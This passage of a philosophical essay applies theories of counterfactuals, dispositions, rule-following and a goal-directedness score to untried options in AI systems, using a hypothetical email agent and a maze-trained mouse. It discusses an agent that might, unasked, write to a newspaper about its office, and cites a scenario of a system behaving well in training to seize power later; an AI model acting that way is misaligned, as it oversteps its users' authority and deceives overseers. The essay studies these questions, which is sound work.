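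However, the answer depends on how the program samples. The note has an 88 percent chance under the first prompt and a 50 percent chance under the second. Suppose the program draws one number between 0 and 1, gets 0.6, and goes down a list of the options. If the note is first on the list, it covers the numbers up to 0.88 under the first prompt but only up to 0.5 under the second, so the agent switches to the newspaper. If the newspaper is first, it covers the numbers up to 0.12 under the first prompt and up to 0.5 under the second, so the agent leaves the note both times. Whether the claim about what the agent would have done is true therefore depends on the order of the list, even though the probabilities are the same.

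Replaying also requires an earlier run whose random numbers can be reused. It can show what the agent would have done in a run this morning if the prompt had been different. If nobody ever ran the agent in the relevant situation, there may be no such numbers, and then only the probability of each action is determined.

### Thousands of inputs at once

People rarely make claims about one exact input. "If it could send email" covers thousands of inputs, with different tool descriptions, instructions and files in the folder. Even believers in middle knowledge don't expect a definite answer to a question this imprecise. *A counterexample to Plantinga's Free Will Defense* gives the example of aliens carving a six-digit number on the far side of the moon. Surely it is neither true that the number would have been even nor true that it would have been odd. According to the paper, defenders of middle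 knowledge usually apply conditional excluded middle to free choices only when the "if" part describes the situation precisely enough.

The four prompts below are invented, and so are the figures. In each, the agent learns that it can send email to any address, finds a troubling file, and either writes to a newspaper or leaves a note for the employee.

| Invented prompt | Chance that it writes to the newspaper | What it does without sampling |
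|---|---|---|
| The file shows that the office overcharged a client | 3% | Leaves a note |
| Same file, and the instructions add "Act on your values" | 70% | Writes to the newspaper |
| Same file, and the instructions add "Ask before you send anything" | 0.1% | Leaves a note |
| The file shows that the office hid a fault in a car's brakes | 55% | Writes to the newspaper |

Without sampling, what the agent does under each prompt is definite. But if all four prompts are equally close to the actual situation and produce different results, Lewis's theory makes both "it would write to the newspaper if it could send email" and "it would not" false, while Stalnaker's makes both indeterminate. Running the agent again won't settle which claim is true, because the open question is which prompt the speaker meant.

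Facts about the actual office may narrow the choice. If the office has overcharged a client, has nothing to do with cars, and never gives its agent extra instructions, then the first prompt is closest, and the agent would leave a note. Someone who says the agent would write to the newspaper may be imagining a different office.

With sampling, one could instead average over the prompts. Suppose an office would use the four prompts 80, 5, 10 and 5 percent of the time. The overall chance of a letter to the newspaper is

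0.80 × 3% + 0.05 × 70% + 0.10 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 55% ≈ 9%.

In an office where the shares are 20, 50, 10 and 20 percent, the probability that the agent contacts the press is about 47 percent. The agent is the same in both offices, so any single figure for this probability depends on the office as much as on the agent.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an urn that holds 90 gold coins, which win, 10 silver coins, which lose, and one plastic coin. If John drew a gold or silver coin, would he win? Some would say he has a 90 percent chance. Others take the question to be about both kinds of coin and answer no, because a silver coin would lose. "If the system could send email, it would behave well" can be read in the same two ways. A developer who has tested typical prompts may mean that it would behave well in most cases, while a critic takes the sentence to mean all cases.

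A claim that doesn't specify the prompt can still be plainly true. If the agent, run without sampling, would leave a note under every prompt the office might have used, it doesn't matter which prompt the speaker had in mind. Stalnaker and Lewis would both accept that the agent would not have written to the newspaper. But to establish this, someone would have to show that the agent would do the same thing under thousands of prompts, most of which nobody has written.

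## Dispositions that have never been triggered

A wine glass can sit in a cabinet for forty years without anyone striking it, and it is fragile the whole time. Fragility is a disposition, a property of responding in a certain way (the display, here breaking) to a certain trigger (here, a blow). A thing can have a disposition without ever meeting the trigger or giving the display. Someone who insists that the retired email agent would have written to a newspaper may mean that the agent was already prone to write, as the glass is already fragile, and never got the chance to show it.

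In the 1920s and 1930s the philosopher Rudolf Carnap tried to define dispositions by what people can observe. His rule for "soluble", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) explains, was that if a thing goes into water, it is soluble exactly when it dissolves. The rule gives no answer for a sugar lump that stays dry, and a similar rule based on the training record would give none for an untried option. Later philosophers turned to counterfactuals instead. According to the simple conditional analysis,

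x is disposed to give display r to trigger s exactly when x would give r if it met s.

On one analysis, a glass in a cabinet is fragile because it would break if someone struck it. That analysis has all the problems of deciding when a "would" claim is true, and it also fails in some cases where everyone agrees on what would happen.

### Finks, masks and mimics

The best-known counterexample comes from C. B. Martin, who published it in 1994 after it had circulated among philosophers for years. An electrician connects a dead wire to a machine that Martin called an electro-fink, which makes the wire live for as long as a conductor touches it. The wire would conduct if a conductor touched it, so under the simple analysis it is disposed to conduct, even though it is dead while nothing touches it. Martin also described a machine that does the reverse, making a live wire dead at the first touch.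 That wire is disposed to conduct before anything touches it, but it would not conduct if a conductor touched it.

A disposition is finkish if its own trigger would remove it before it could show. Critics objected that Martin's machine would have to work instantly, which ordinary causes do not. David Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, replied that it only has to be quick, because some dispositions take time to show. For example, an ordinary circuit breaker is quick enough to prevent electrocution, because it cuts off the current before enough has passed to kill anyone.

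A mask prevents a disposition from showing without removing it. Mark Johnston's example is a fragile glass in protective packing, which would survive a blow even though the packing has not changed the glass. Alexander Bird called such things antidotes. *Antidotes for Dispositional Essentialism* (Schrenk 2010) recounts Bird's example of a uranium pile that is disposed to undergo a catastrophic chain reaction above a critical mass. If the pile's radioactivity rises, a safety mechanism pushes boron rods into it to absorb the radiation.

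In a mimic case, an object would behave as if it had a disposition that it lacks. Lewis describes a styrofoam dish that makes a distinctive sound when struck. A man who hates styrofoam hears the sound and tears the dish apart. Schlosser, in *Lewis’ conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, repeats an example of an iron cooking pot attached to a grenade with a sensitive detonator. The pot would break if struck, even though iron pots aren't fragile.

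### Lewis's repair

Lewis thought a more careful counterfactual could deal with finks. He imagined a sorcerer who grows fond of one glass from a production line and resolves to toughen it by a spell the moment anyone strikes it. Until then he does nothing. The glass is physically identical to the others, which are fragile, so Lewis concluded that it is fragile too. What protects it is a disposition of the sorcerer. Lewis's reformed analysis, which he called "an unlovely mouthful", comes to this:

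x is disposed at time t to give display r to trigger s exactly when x has at t some intrinsic property B such that, for some later time t′, if x met s at t and kept B until t′, then s and B would together cause x to give r, with B supplying everything that x itself contributes to the cause.

A property is intrinsic if it concerns how a thing is in itself, apart from its surroundings. Lewis illustrates this with Willie, a weakling and a pacifist whose very large brother is neither. Anyone who bothers Willie will regret it, but the disposition responsible belongs to his brother, because the brother is the strong one.

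Lewis's requirement that the glass keep B until t′ deals with the sorcerer case. The spell would change the glass's structure, so Lewis asks what a blow would do if the glass kept its original structure long enough to break. It would break, so the glass counts as fragile. The analysis also correctly counts the dead wire as dead, because B must be a property the wire already has, and the wire gets the relevant property only when something touches it.

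B must also help cause the display. Otherwise any lasting property would qualify, such as the glass's color. And B must be everything the thing itself contributes to the display, because part of a cause may be present long before the rest. For example, GPT-2's low scores for existing words helped cause the flood of "Aragorn". Those scores were there before Hewitt added the name, but the weights for the name were not, so it would be odd to say that GPT-2 had been disposed to write "Aragorn" all along.

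Lewis rejected the seemingly simpler requirement that nothing inside the thing changes. If a glass stayed exactly the same inside when struck, it would have no vibrations or spreading cracks, so it wouldn't break. A network also has to change inside to respond, since each new input produces new numbers in its layers and only the weights stay the same.

Masks still defeat the reformed analysis. A glass in packing keeps its structure when struck but doesn't break, so under the analysis it isn't disposed to break. Lewis answered by describing the trigger more fully. A poison, for example, is a substance that kills if someone swallows it *without its antidote*, and a packed glass is disposed to break if someone strikes it without the packing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out a problem with this answer. If the packed glass is not disposed to break when struck, while an identical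 unpacked one is, then a disposition no longer depends only on how the thing is in itself. Lewis had called the sorcerer's glass fragile because he took dispositions to depend only on that.

Turyn objects in *On dispositional masks* that the list of things ideal conditions must exclude never ends. Handfield, in *Unfinkable dispositions*, instead defines ideal conditions as the absence of any outside fink or antidote, but admits that this is not a satisfying analysis. To know what counts as an antidote, one must already know which disposition it works against. When people call a glass fragile, they take for granted that a blow affects whether the glass breaks only by acting on the glass's own structure, and Schlosser's repair starts from this assumption.

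### Weights, prompts and filters

The weights are the natural candidate for Lewis's property B in a trained system. They are intrinsic to the network, they help cause every output, and they normally stay the same while the system is in use. To apply Lewis's analysis to the email agent, we ask what it would write if the office connected the tool and the weights stayed the same.

Training that starts when the option appears works like a fink. Suppose the agent's developer, like the sorcerer, has resolved to retrain it as soon as any office gives it a way to send mail. The agent may be disposed to write to newspapers now, even if retraining would remove that disposition before it did any harm. But a model can write a letter in seconds, and retraining usually takes hours or more, so it would come too late to stop the first letter. It could stop a scheme that needs months, much as the circuit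 breaker stops an electrocution partway.

The mouse that learned to leave after stumbling through the hatch is like the dead wire. Its later behavior doesn't show that it was disposed to leave before the hatch opened. Lewis also describes a glass that would lose one basis for fragility when struck and immediately gain another. It would break, but not because of what made it fragile before it was struck. Similarly, a system that takes an option after retraining may already have been disposed to take it, but for unrelated reasons, so its new behavior is weak evidence about the old weights.

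The clearest example of a mask is a filter, such as a separate program that reads the agent's outgoing mail and deletes anything addressed to a newspaper. Like the boron rods, the filter acts on the result without changing its source. Turyn adds that a mask need not be perfect. If the agent would write to a newspaper in 3 percent of cases and the filter catches nine letters in ten, a letter gets through in 0.3 percent of cases, and the filter is a mask even when it misses one. It is also a mask if the agent never writes a letter, just as packing protects a glass that nobody drops.

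Turyn distinguishes the glass, which has a masked disposition to break, from the package of glass and wrapping, which has no such disposition. Vetter, in *Counterpossibles (not only) for dispositionalists*, suggests that when people deny that a packed glass would break if struck, they do so because they have the whole package in mind. Two people arguing about whether a chatbot "would" explain how to make a weapon can likewise be talking about different things, one about the model and the other about the product, including its filter. The mouse's blocked digging is a borderline case because the mask works inside the rule that turns scores into moves. The network has weights for digging, but the trained system includes that rule and never digs while the mask is on.

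Outside software can also produce a mimic. Suppose the office's mail server copies every message containing the word "safety" to a regulator. The agent drafts a memo about a fire drill, and the regulator receives it. Lewis's analysis does not exclude this case, because the agent keeps its weights and they help cause the memo to arrive. In the case of the styrofoam dish, Lewis replied that "fragile" implies breaking by a certain direct and standard process, which does not include being torn up by an angry man. He did not think every such word implies a direct process. A virus that destroys the body's defenses is still lethal if other infections do the killing. "It would report its user" seems to work like "fragile", because it implies that the agent picks the recipient and the content. "It is dangerous to connect to the mail server" is more like "lethal", so the fire-drill memo does count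 as evidence that connecting the agent is dangerous.

A system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer or customer gives a model, is less like the packing around a glass. "Ask before you send anything" can act as a mask by making a letter to the press much less likely. But packing is separate from the glass, whereas a prompt enters the same calculation as everything else the model reads. It is also easy to say what an unpacked glass is, but a model without its instructions isn't in a neutral state, because it still has to respond to some input, and an empty input is unusual too. Somebody therefore has to choose which prompt to treat as normal before we can say whether "Ask before you send anything" masks a disposition to write or "Act on your values" masks a disposition to keep quiet.

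Conditions inside a system can also make it hard to say what the system is disposed to do. Kittle discusses Randolph Clarke's example of a strong man who acquires an inner condition that saps his strength, but only in certain circumstances. Philosophers disagree about whether he is still strong in those circumstances, and Sungho Choi denies that a fink can be inside the thing itself. Lewis thought that it can, so that one glass may be disposed both to break when struck and not to break. Safety training raises the same puzzle because it changes the model's weights rather than adding something outside the model. If some of the weights would produce a letter to the press and others reliably stop it, Lewis could say that the agent has two opposed dispositions, while Choi could say that it is not disposed to write the letter.

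Being based in the weights is also a very easy condition for a disposition to meet. The same weights underlie the agent's replies to a troubling file, a birthday invitation and a page of random letters. On Lewis's analysis, if the weights are fixed and there is no sampling, the agent has a disposition for every exact input it could receive. Having one of these dispositions is no sign of a goal, because it means only that the network calculates a certain output from a certain input.

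### A suitable share of the cases

Randomness causes a further problem for Lewis. Hájek, in *Minkish dispositions*, describes a fragile glass that has a 10 percent chance of surviving a blow. If it is struck and survives, no property of the glass joined with the blow to cause breaking, yet the glass was fragile. A partial remedy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Prior, Pargetter and Jackson, is to require only that the property and the trigger be enough for a certain *chance* of the display. Weights and a prompt do fix such a chance. Turyn adds that a chance failure like this is not masking, just as a coin's disposition to land tails is not masked when it lands heads. Similarly, if an agent with a 70 percent chance of writing a letter doesn't write it in one run, that is no evidence that anything held it back.

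Vague triggers are harder to handle this way. Hájek's other glass is delicate everywhere except for one strong spot, so it is obviously fragile. But "It would break if struck" is false, since someone might hit the strong spot. "It would probably break if struck" also fails, because a blow to that spot would probably leave the glass whole.

Manley and Wasserman (2008), in *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, therefore propose that a thing is disposed to give a display if it would do so in a suitable proportion of the cases where the trigger occurs, rather than in a single such case. Each case specifies everything that affects the result, such as the height of a fall, the hardness of the floor and whether a sorcerer is watching. A glass is fragile if it would break in enough of these cases. Finks and masks pose little difficulty for this account, since they prevent the display in some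 cases but leave plenty of others unaffected. The account also explains how one glass can be more fragile than another, which a simple "would" conditional cannot explain because it has no degrees.

How often something must act a certain way to count as disposed to do so depends on the disposition and on who is asking. Hájek thinks rattlesnakes may count as disposed to attack when provoked even if they attack less than half the time, at least when the speaker is comparing them with gentler snakes. A low rate of taking an option therefore doesn't settle whether a system is disposed to take it.

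In a hypothetical test of the email agent, testers write 1,000 prompts that offer the option of writing to a newspaper. Of these, 950 are ordinary and 50 are high-pressure, with a deadline, a victim and nobody else to tell. The testers run the agent once on each prompt.

| Prompts | Number | Times the agent writes to the newspaper | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 950 | 2 | 0.2% |
| High-pressure | 50 | 38 | 76% |
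| All | 1,000 | 40 | 4% |

The 4 percent is an accurate count, but it describes neither group. It comes from the testers' decision to make one prompt in twenty high-pressure. If high-pressure cases have a share w of the total weight, the overall rate is

0.76w + 0.0021(1 − w).

With w at one in a thousand the rate is about 0.3 percent, and with w at one half it is about 38 percent.

Even the ranking of two agents can reverse when the mix of cases changes. Suppose a second agent writes to the newspaper in 57 of the ordinary cases and 3 of the high-pressure ones, which is 6 percent of each group and 6 percent overall. It is more disposed to write than the first agent on the testers' mix, but less disposed once high-pressure cases make up more than about 7.6 percent of the weight.

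Manley and Wasserman let context help decide which proportion is suitable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that many things are supposed to affect a case's weight, including how close it is to the actual situation, and that nobody has supplied a standard for comparing the sizes of infinite sets of cases. For a language model, the number of prompts below a given length is finite, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ prompts of 100 tokens, almost all of them gibberish. Counting them equally would make the agent's disposition depend on how it responds to gibberish. Weighting them by how often people send them avoids that, but makes the disposition depend on who the customers are, much as the averages in the previous section depended on the office.

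For many purposes it is better to report the two rates separately and state what distinguishes the groups, especially when someone may search for the bad cases. Achilles was hard to wound except at the heel, but an enemy who knew this could aim there. By Manley and Wasserman's standard, an agent that takes a dangerous option under one prompt in a million is barely disposed to take it, but the agent is still unsafe to offer to someone who has found that prompt.

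### Impossible triggers and changed locks

The glass in the cabinet could still meet its trigger, but Carrie Jenkins and Daniel Nolan argue that some dispositions could not show under any circumstances. Vetter reports their example of Jane, who is disposed to be surprised if there is a detectable round square in front of her. Another of their examples is Heidi, who is disposed to produce a proof of a mathematical conjecture if there is one. The conjecture is false, though nobody has refuted it yet, so there can be no proof. Jenkins and Nolan think computers can have such dispositions too.

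Dispositions with impossible triggers are a problem for the simple analysis. On the standard theories of Stalnaker and Lewis, a counterfactual with an impossible "if" part is automatically true. It is therefore true that Jane would be surprised by a round square, but also that a brick would be, so the simple analysis implies that the brick is disposed to be surprised by one.

Vetter denies that there are impossible dispositions. Her argument uses Hesperus (the evening star) and Phosphorus (the morning star), which are both Venus. If there are impossible dispositions, then an astronomer, Hari, is presumably disposed to make a great discovery if Hesperus is not Phosphorus. A disposition concerns the planet itself, so replacing one name with the other should make no difference. But the replacement implies that Hari is disposed to make a great discovery if Phosphorus is not Phosphorus, which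 seems false. Vetter concludes that Hari never had such a disposition. She thinks a simpler explanation of Jane's case is that Jane is disposed to be surprised if she *believes* that there is a round square in front of her.

That explanation suits a network well, because the email agent receives text, and text can describe things that do not or could not exist. A prompt can mention a working email tool whether or not the tool works, so the trigger for *trying* to write to a newspaper is possible. Heidi's case is different, as Vetter points out, because proving something requires that it be true. Getting a letter to a newspaper likewise requires a real connection, which no prompt can supply. But a missing connection is a practical obstacle that an employee could fix in an afternoon. Few claims about untried options need the impossible dispositions that Vetter and her opponents disagree about.

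Some dispositions depend on an object's surroundings. A key is disposed to open a certain front door. If the owner changes the lock, the key loses that disposition, though the key itself has not changed. Jennifer McKitrick argues that many dispositions are extrinsic in this way, including weight, visibility and vulnerability. Some philosophers reply that the key's only real disposition is to open locks of a certain *type*, and that the key keeps this disposition when the lock is changed. McKitrick rejects this reply. Vetter accepts that the key has a disposition to open that particular door, but holds that all extrinsic dispositions are grounded in intrinsic ones.

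Hájek ties ordinary dispositions to their surroundings too. He argues that a match in his kitchen is disposed to light, but an identical match in a vacuum is not. He would also say that the sorcerer's glass is fragile but not disposed to break when struck, because the sorcerer is part of its situation. Lewis would say the glass is disposed to break even with the sorcerer there. They agree about what would happen to the glass, but disagree about whether its surroundings help determine what it is disposed to do.

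Whether lacking an option removes a disposition or only hides it therefore depends on the disposition. Before the office connects the email tool, the agent may already be disposed to address a letter to a newspaper when it reads that it can send mail and finds a troubling file. That disposition is untriggered, like the fragility of the glass in the cabinet, because the weights that would produce the letter exist but the prompt has not arrived. If the prompt arrives and a filter deletes the letter, the disposition is masked. In either case, the agent lacks the power to get a story into the paper, just as a key lacks the power to open a door with a new lock. Connecting the tool gives the agent that power without changing its weights.

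The training program blocked digging by masking that output, which left its weights in place. But if the network had outputs only for the four moves, it would have no weights for digging and there would be nothing to mask. An engineer could add a fifth output later, and the mouse might then dig all day, but it would have acquired the disposition to dig from the engineer.

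## Why the same record fits many goals

The mouse has fetched cheese in a million runs, so its goal seems to be to get the cheese. But the runs fit another goal just as well, which is to get the cheese unless there is a hatch, and to leave if there is one. The two goals call for the same moves in every cage without a hatch, and the mouse has never been in any other kind. One argument starts from this observation and ends by denying that the mouse has any determinate goal about hatches:

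1. The training record contains no case of the untried option.
2. Goals that differ only about the option predict the same behavior wherever the option is missing.
3. So those goals predict the same training record.
4. So the record does not choose between them.
5. So there is no fact about which of them the system has.

Premise 1 is true by the definition of an untried option. Premise 2 needs a restriction, because a goal can affect behavior before the option exists. A mouse that wanted to leave, for example, might spend its runs nosing along the outer wall. The premise holds only for goals that don't change the system's behavior until the option appears. "Get the cheese unless there is a hatch" is one of these, since a mouse with that goal has no reason to look for a hatch or make one.

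With that restriction, steps 3 and 4 follow. The standard rule for updating on evidence is

odds after the record = odds before it × P(record | goal A) / P(record | goal B),

and when both goals predict the same record, the last fraction is 1. So the record leaves the odds where they were, which need not be even. Someone who began by thinking the plain goal a thousand times likelier than the one with the hatch should still think so after a million runs.

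Step 5 follows from step 4 only if we add the premise that nothing apart from the record could give the mouse one goal rather than the other. But the mouse also has weights, and as with digging, these can differ between two networks with identical records.

### Grue

Nelson Goodman invented the best-known example of evidence that fits two hypotheses equally well. An object is "grue" if it is green before a certain time, say the start of 2100, and blue from then on. Every emerald that anyone has examined was green, which fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "all emeralds are green". But the two hypotheses predict different colors from 2100 on. Nobody expects emeralds to turn blue, and Goodman's problem was to explain what makes the prediction that they will stay green better.

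Goodman answered the complaint that "grue" has a date hidden in it by arguing that this depends on the language one starts from. The same argument applies to goals. Let "cheeve" mean to get the cheese if there is no hatch and to leave if there is one. Let "leese" mean to try to leave if there is no hatch and to get the cheese if there is one. To someone who grew up with these two words, a mouse that always goes for the cheese has the peculiar goal, because it cheeves until there is a hatch and then leeses. Which goal needs an "unless" in its description therefore depends on the vocabulary.

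The grue example supports the argument only up to step 4. Emeralds will have some color in 2100, whatever today's evidence favors, and a mouse with given weights has definite probabilities for its moves at a hatch. Training methods also have an inductive bias, which means they tend to reach some of the functions that fit the training data and not others. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* points out that a network trained on 992 four-digit addition problems can go on to solve others, though nearly every function that fits the 992 gets most of the others wrong.

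### Quus

Saul Kripke's argument comes closer to step 5. In a 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein, Kripke imagined someone who has only ever added numbers below 57, and who now works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. A skeptic objects that the answer should have been 5, because by "plus" this person has always meant a different function, quus:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57;
x quus y = 5, otherwise.

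Every sum the person has ever done fits quus as well as plus. The skeptic asks what fact about the person makes it true that they meant plus. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains, the question is whether there is such a fact, not how anyone could know it. The skeptic grants the person a perfect memory, accepts any fact about their mind or behavior as a candidate, and argues that none of the candidates makes it true that they meant plus. If the skeptic is right, what the person meant is indeterminate.

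An obvious answer is that the person would have said 125 at any time if someone had asked. This appeals to a disposition rather than past behavior, and dispositions also help rule out some descriptions of the mouse's goal. If the weights would also send the mouse to the cheese in grids with a hatch, then "get the cheese unless there is a hatch" is the wrong description of its goal, even if it fits the training record.

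Kripke's skeptic accepts all such dispositions and proposes a different rival to addition. Some numbers are so long that nobody could live long enough to add them. A function that the Internet Encyclopedia calls "skaddition" matches addition for every pair of numbers small enough for the person to have any disposition to add them, and gives 5 for all other pairs. It fits both what the person has said and what they would say. The mouse's equivalent would be "get the cheese unless the cage has more squares than the network can take in". This goal and the plain one would produce the same behavior on every grid the mouse could receive, so nobody needs to worry about the difference.

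Mistakes are a more serious difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes Smith, who always forgets to carry and so answers 28 to 19 + 19. People want to say that Smith means addition and gets it wrong, but if his dispositions determine what he means, he is correctly computing some other function. Similarly, if the mouse goes out through the hatch, leaving may be part of its goal, or it may be after the cheese and go wrong when its input contains a 4. The maze network that Mini and colleagues studied raises the same question wherever it reached neither the cheese nor the corner. The policy gives exact probabilities for every grid, but those probabilities don't determine whether any action is an error. Kripke thought the root of the trouble was that dispositions concern what someone *will* answer, while a meaning determines what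 they *should* answer. A goal likewise determines what would count as success.

Kripke called the conclusion that nobody means anything "insane and intolerable", and looked for a way to accommodate the argument without accepting that conclusion. The argument applies to people at least as much as to networks. If it showed that the email agent has no determinate goal about newspapers, it would show the same about the employee who checks the agent's letters. So the argument gives no special reason to doubt that AI systems have goals.

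### Good conditions and natural contents

Some replies still appeal to dispositions but count only those that show under good conditions. Simon Blackburn compared the person adding to a glass, which is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri even though it would decay long before it got there. The person might likewise be disposed to give the sum of numbers too long to read. Paul Boghossian answered that the glass could arrive with its structure intact, whereas the person might need a brain the size of the universe and so couldn't keep the same nature. The skeptic adds that nobody knows what somebody with such a brain would say.

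In Jared Warren's 2020 version, which allows for mistakes, someone means addition if they are stably disposed to give the sum in the overwhelming majority of normal situations. Normal situations are ones where they are clear-headed, and not drunk, exhausted or affected by mind-altering chemicals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a clear-headed person who meant quus might also keep giving the sum by mistake. Ruling this out would require defining "normal" situations partly as ones where the person means addition, which is what the account was supposed to explain.

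What we conclude about a system's goal for an untried option depends on whether we count situations that offer the option as normal conditions, and neither choice is wrong. If normal cages are the kind the mouse trained in, its behavior at a hatch doesn't count toward its goal, and the training record again fits both goals. If "normal" means only that the hardware works and nobody has damaged the weights, a cage with a hatch is as normal as any other. A mouse that leaves by every hatch then has leaving as part of its goal, and we can't call it a cheese-seeker that makes a mistake.

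David Lewis held that some properties are more natural than others, meaning that the things that share them are really alike. Dorr and Hawthorne, in *Naturalness*, give the example of being negatively charged, which Lewis would count as much more natural than being either negatively charged or part of a spoon. Lewis also held that more natural properties are more eligible to be what a thought is about, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to David Lewis's Metaphysics*. On this view, when a person's use fits both plus and quus, the person means plus because quadding is "worse by a disjunction". "Get the cheese unless there is a hatch, and then leave" is worse than "get the cheese" in the same way.

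Boghossian objects that no obvious notion of naturalness covers both physical properties like charge and mathematical functions like addition. Another objection is that people usually know what they mean without working out which candidate is most natural. This second objection has little force for the mouse, which makes no statements about its own goals, but it might matter for a language model that makes such statements.

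Even if Lewis is right, naturalness excludes fewer goals than it seems to. It counts against goals made by joining two unrelated parts, but most of the rival goals that worry people about AI aren't like that. In the scenario Carlsmith assessed, a system behaves well in training only to gain power later, and its goal has no exception built into it. The email agent's months of approved letters fit both "write what the employee would approve" and "get problems to someone who can fix them", which are ordinary human goals. The two goals imply different actions toward the newspaper, and naturalness doesn't obviously favor either.

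### What a frog snaps at

A frog snaps at flies, which in its pond are also small black moving dots. The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked which of the two the frog is aiming at. Evolution shaped the frog's nerves, but Fodor argued that it can't have favored frogs that aim at flies over frogs that aim at dots, because both catch the same number of flies. He called this the disjunction problem, since "fly or black dot" and "fly or pellet" also fit the frog's past snaps, as long as no pellet has ever passed it. He used the problem first against theories that explain the content of a mental state by its evolutionary history, and later against the theory of natural selection itself.

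Rosenberg (2012), in *How Jerry Fodor slid down the slippery slope to Anti-Darwinism*, accepts much of the argument but draws the opposite conclusion. Rosenberg argues that natural selection only filters out what does badly. If a harmful gene sits next to a useful one on a chromosome, selection can't remove the harmful gene until some accident separates the two. Similarly, it can't separate "fly" from "fly or pellet" before there are pellets. Rosenberg concludes that no theory of content has to solve the disjunction problem, because the frog's state doesn't have a content that precise.

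This fits the maze network well, because its training never separated going to the cheese from going to the corner. The network's policy is exact, but "it wants the cheese" and "it wants the corner" are both rough descriptions of it. Similarly, the frog's nerves may determine whether it snaps at a passing pellet, even if nothing determines whether that snap is a mistake.

*Darwin and Disjunction* argues that the frog's brain state has a more precise content, because the state counts as the solution to a problem posed by selection only under certain descriptions. Theories of how animals forage need to describe the frog as eating flies, since eating flies keeps it alive and eating black dots as such doesn't. The matching idea for a trained system is that its goal is whatever the reward was for, but this is a weak guide to how the system will behave in new situations, as the maze network's trips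 to the corner show.

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* applies Rosenberg's reply to AI, as part of a wider case that goals are patterns in behavior rather than inner causes. It argues that training doesn't have to give a system exactly the right content, only make it behave well in all the situations it is likely to meet. It says such a system is aimed at the right things in every sense that matters in practice. But a new option can change which situations are likely. The frog does well with an imprecise content in a pond full of flies, but badly once children start shooting pellets across the water. Connecting the email tool similarly changes the situations the agent is likely to meet, and its good behavior until then was in the earlier ones.

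### A score for goals

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn the idea that a goal is whatever predicts behavior into a number. They represent a goal by a utility function U, which gives each outcome a value. A system can pursue U well or badly, so for every average level of utility that the system could reach, they take the most random policy that reaches it. These policies serve as predictions of how a system with that goal would behave at each level of skill. The score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is the success of the best of these predictions, compared with guessing that all actions are equally likely. ("Entropy" is a measure of randomness.)

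For a single choice among n actions, the most random policies have the familiar softmax form. If u(d, s) is the average utility of action d in situation s, then

π_β(d | s) = e^(β·u(d, s)) / Σ e^(β·u(d′, s)),

where the sum runs over all the available actions d′, and β measures how reliably the system picks the better ones. The score of the actual policy π is

MEG_U(π) = max over β of the average of [log π_β(d | s) − log(1/n)],

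where the average is over the situations that arise and the actions that π takes in them. For a series of choices, the terms add up, and the value of each action also has to include what the system can do afterwards.

MacDermott and colleagues illustrate the score with a mouse of their own. Cheese lies to its left or right with equal probability, and the mouse moves toward it 80 percent of the time. The utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, so the model gives moving toward the cheese a probability of e^β / (e^β + e^(−β)). The best prediction makes this 0.8, which requires β = log 2. Using natural logarithms, the average log probability is

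0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 ≈ −0.50.

Guessing gives log ½ ≈ −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went toward the cheese would score the maximum, 0.69, and so would one that always went away from it, because the measure gives the same score for reliably failing at a goal as for reliably achieving it.

The paper proves three basic properties:

- *Proposition 3.1.* Multiplying a utility function by any number except zero, or adding a constant to it, leaves the score unchanged.
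- *Proposition 3.2.* The score is never below zero, which is what a completely random policy gets, and never above the sum of log n over all the choices.
- *Proposition 3.3.* If the system's choices can't affect the utility, the score is zero.

The proof of the third is short. If nothing the system does affects the utility, every policy reaches the same average utility. The most random of these policies picks all actions equally often, so using it to predict the system's actions is the same as guessing at random.

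Another theorem is that if a system can affect an end only through certain means, it scores at least as high for the means as for the end. For example, if the email agent can affect what clients believe only through the letters in the folder, it will look at least as intent on the letters as on the clients' beliefs.

A policy can also score higher for a goal other than the one it was computed for. In a grid with a cliff along one edge, MacDermott and colleagues computed the best policy for reaching any of four goal squares. The policy scored 18.9 for that goal, but they searched other utility functions and found some for which it scored about 35.4. It always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a goal limited to those squares predicted its path better.

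### Adding something the mouse can't reach

In a closed cage, Proposition 3.3 gives the goal of being outside a score of zero, however the mouse behaves. A mixed goal does better. Keep the utility of +1 for cheese and −1 for no cheese, and subtract 100 whenever the mouse ends up inside the cage. A mouse with this utility function would care far more about getting out than about cheese. But in a cage with no hatch it always ends up inside, so the values of its two moves are

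toward the cheese: 1 − 100 = −99;
away from the cheese: −1 − 100 = −101.

The predicted probability of moving toward the cheese is then

e^(−99β) / (e^(−99β) + e^(−101β)) = e^β / (e^β + e^(−β)),

after multiplying the top and bottom by e^(100β). This is the same prediction as before for every β, so the best one is the same too, and the score is again 0.19. The size of the penalty makes no difference. An outcome that no action can affect adds the same amount to the average utility of every policy, so the most random policy at each level of success stays the same, for one choice or for a thousand. It amounts to adding a constant, as in Proposition 3.1.

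Opening a hatch distinguishes the two goals. In this invented case, the mouse can now also leave without the cheese. It leaves 80 percent of the time and makes each of the other two moves 10 percent of the time. The cheese utility assigns +1 and −1 to those two moves and −1 to leaving, while the mixed utility assigns them −99 and −101 and leaving −1.

| Utility function | Score in the closed cage | Score with the hatch open |
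|---|---|---|
| Cheese only | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Cheese, minus 100 for staying inside | 0.19 | 0.46 |

The 0.15 comes from the mouse avoiding the cheese, since the measure doesn't distinguish avoiding it from pursuing it. If the mouse had instead gone for the cheese 80 percent of the time, the cheese utility would have scored 0.46 and the mixed utility would have scored less.

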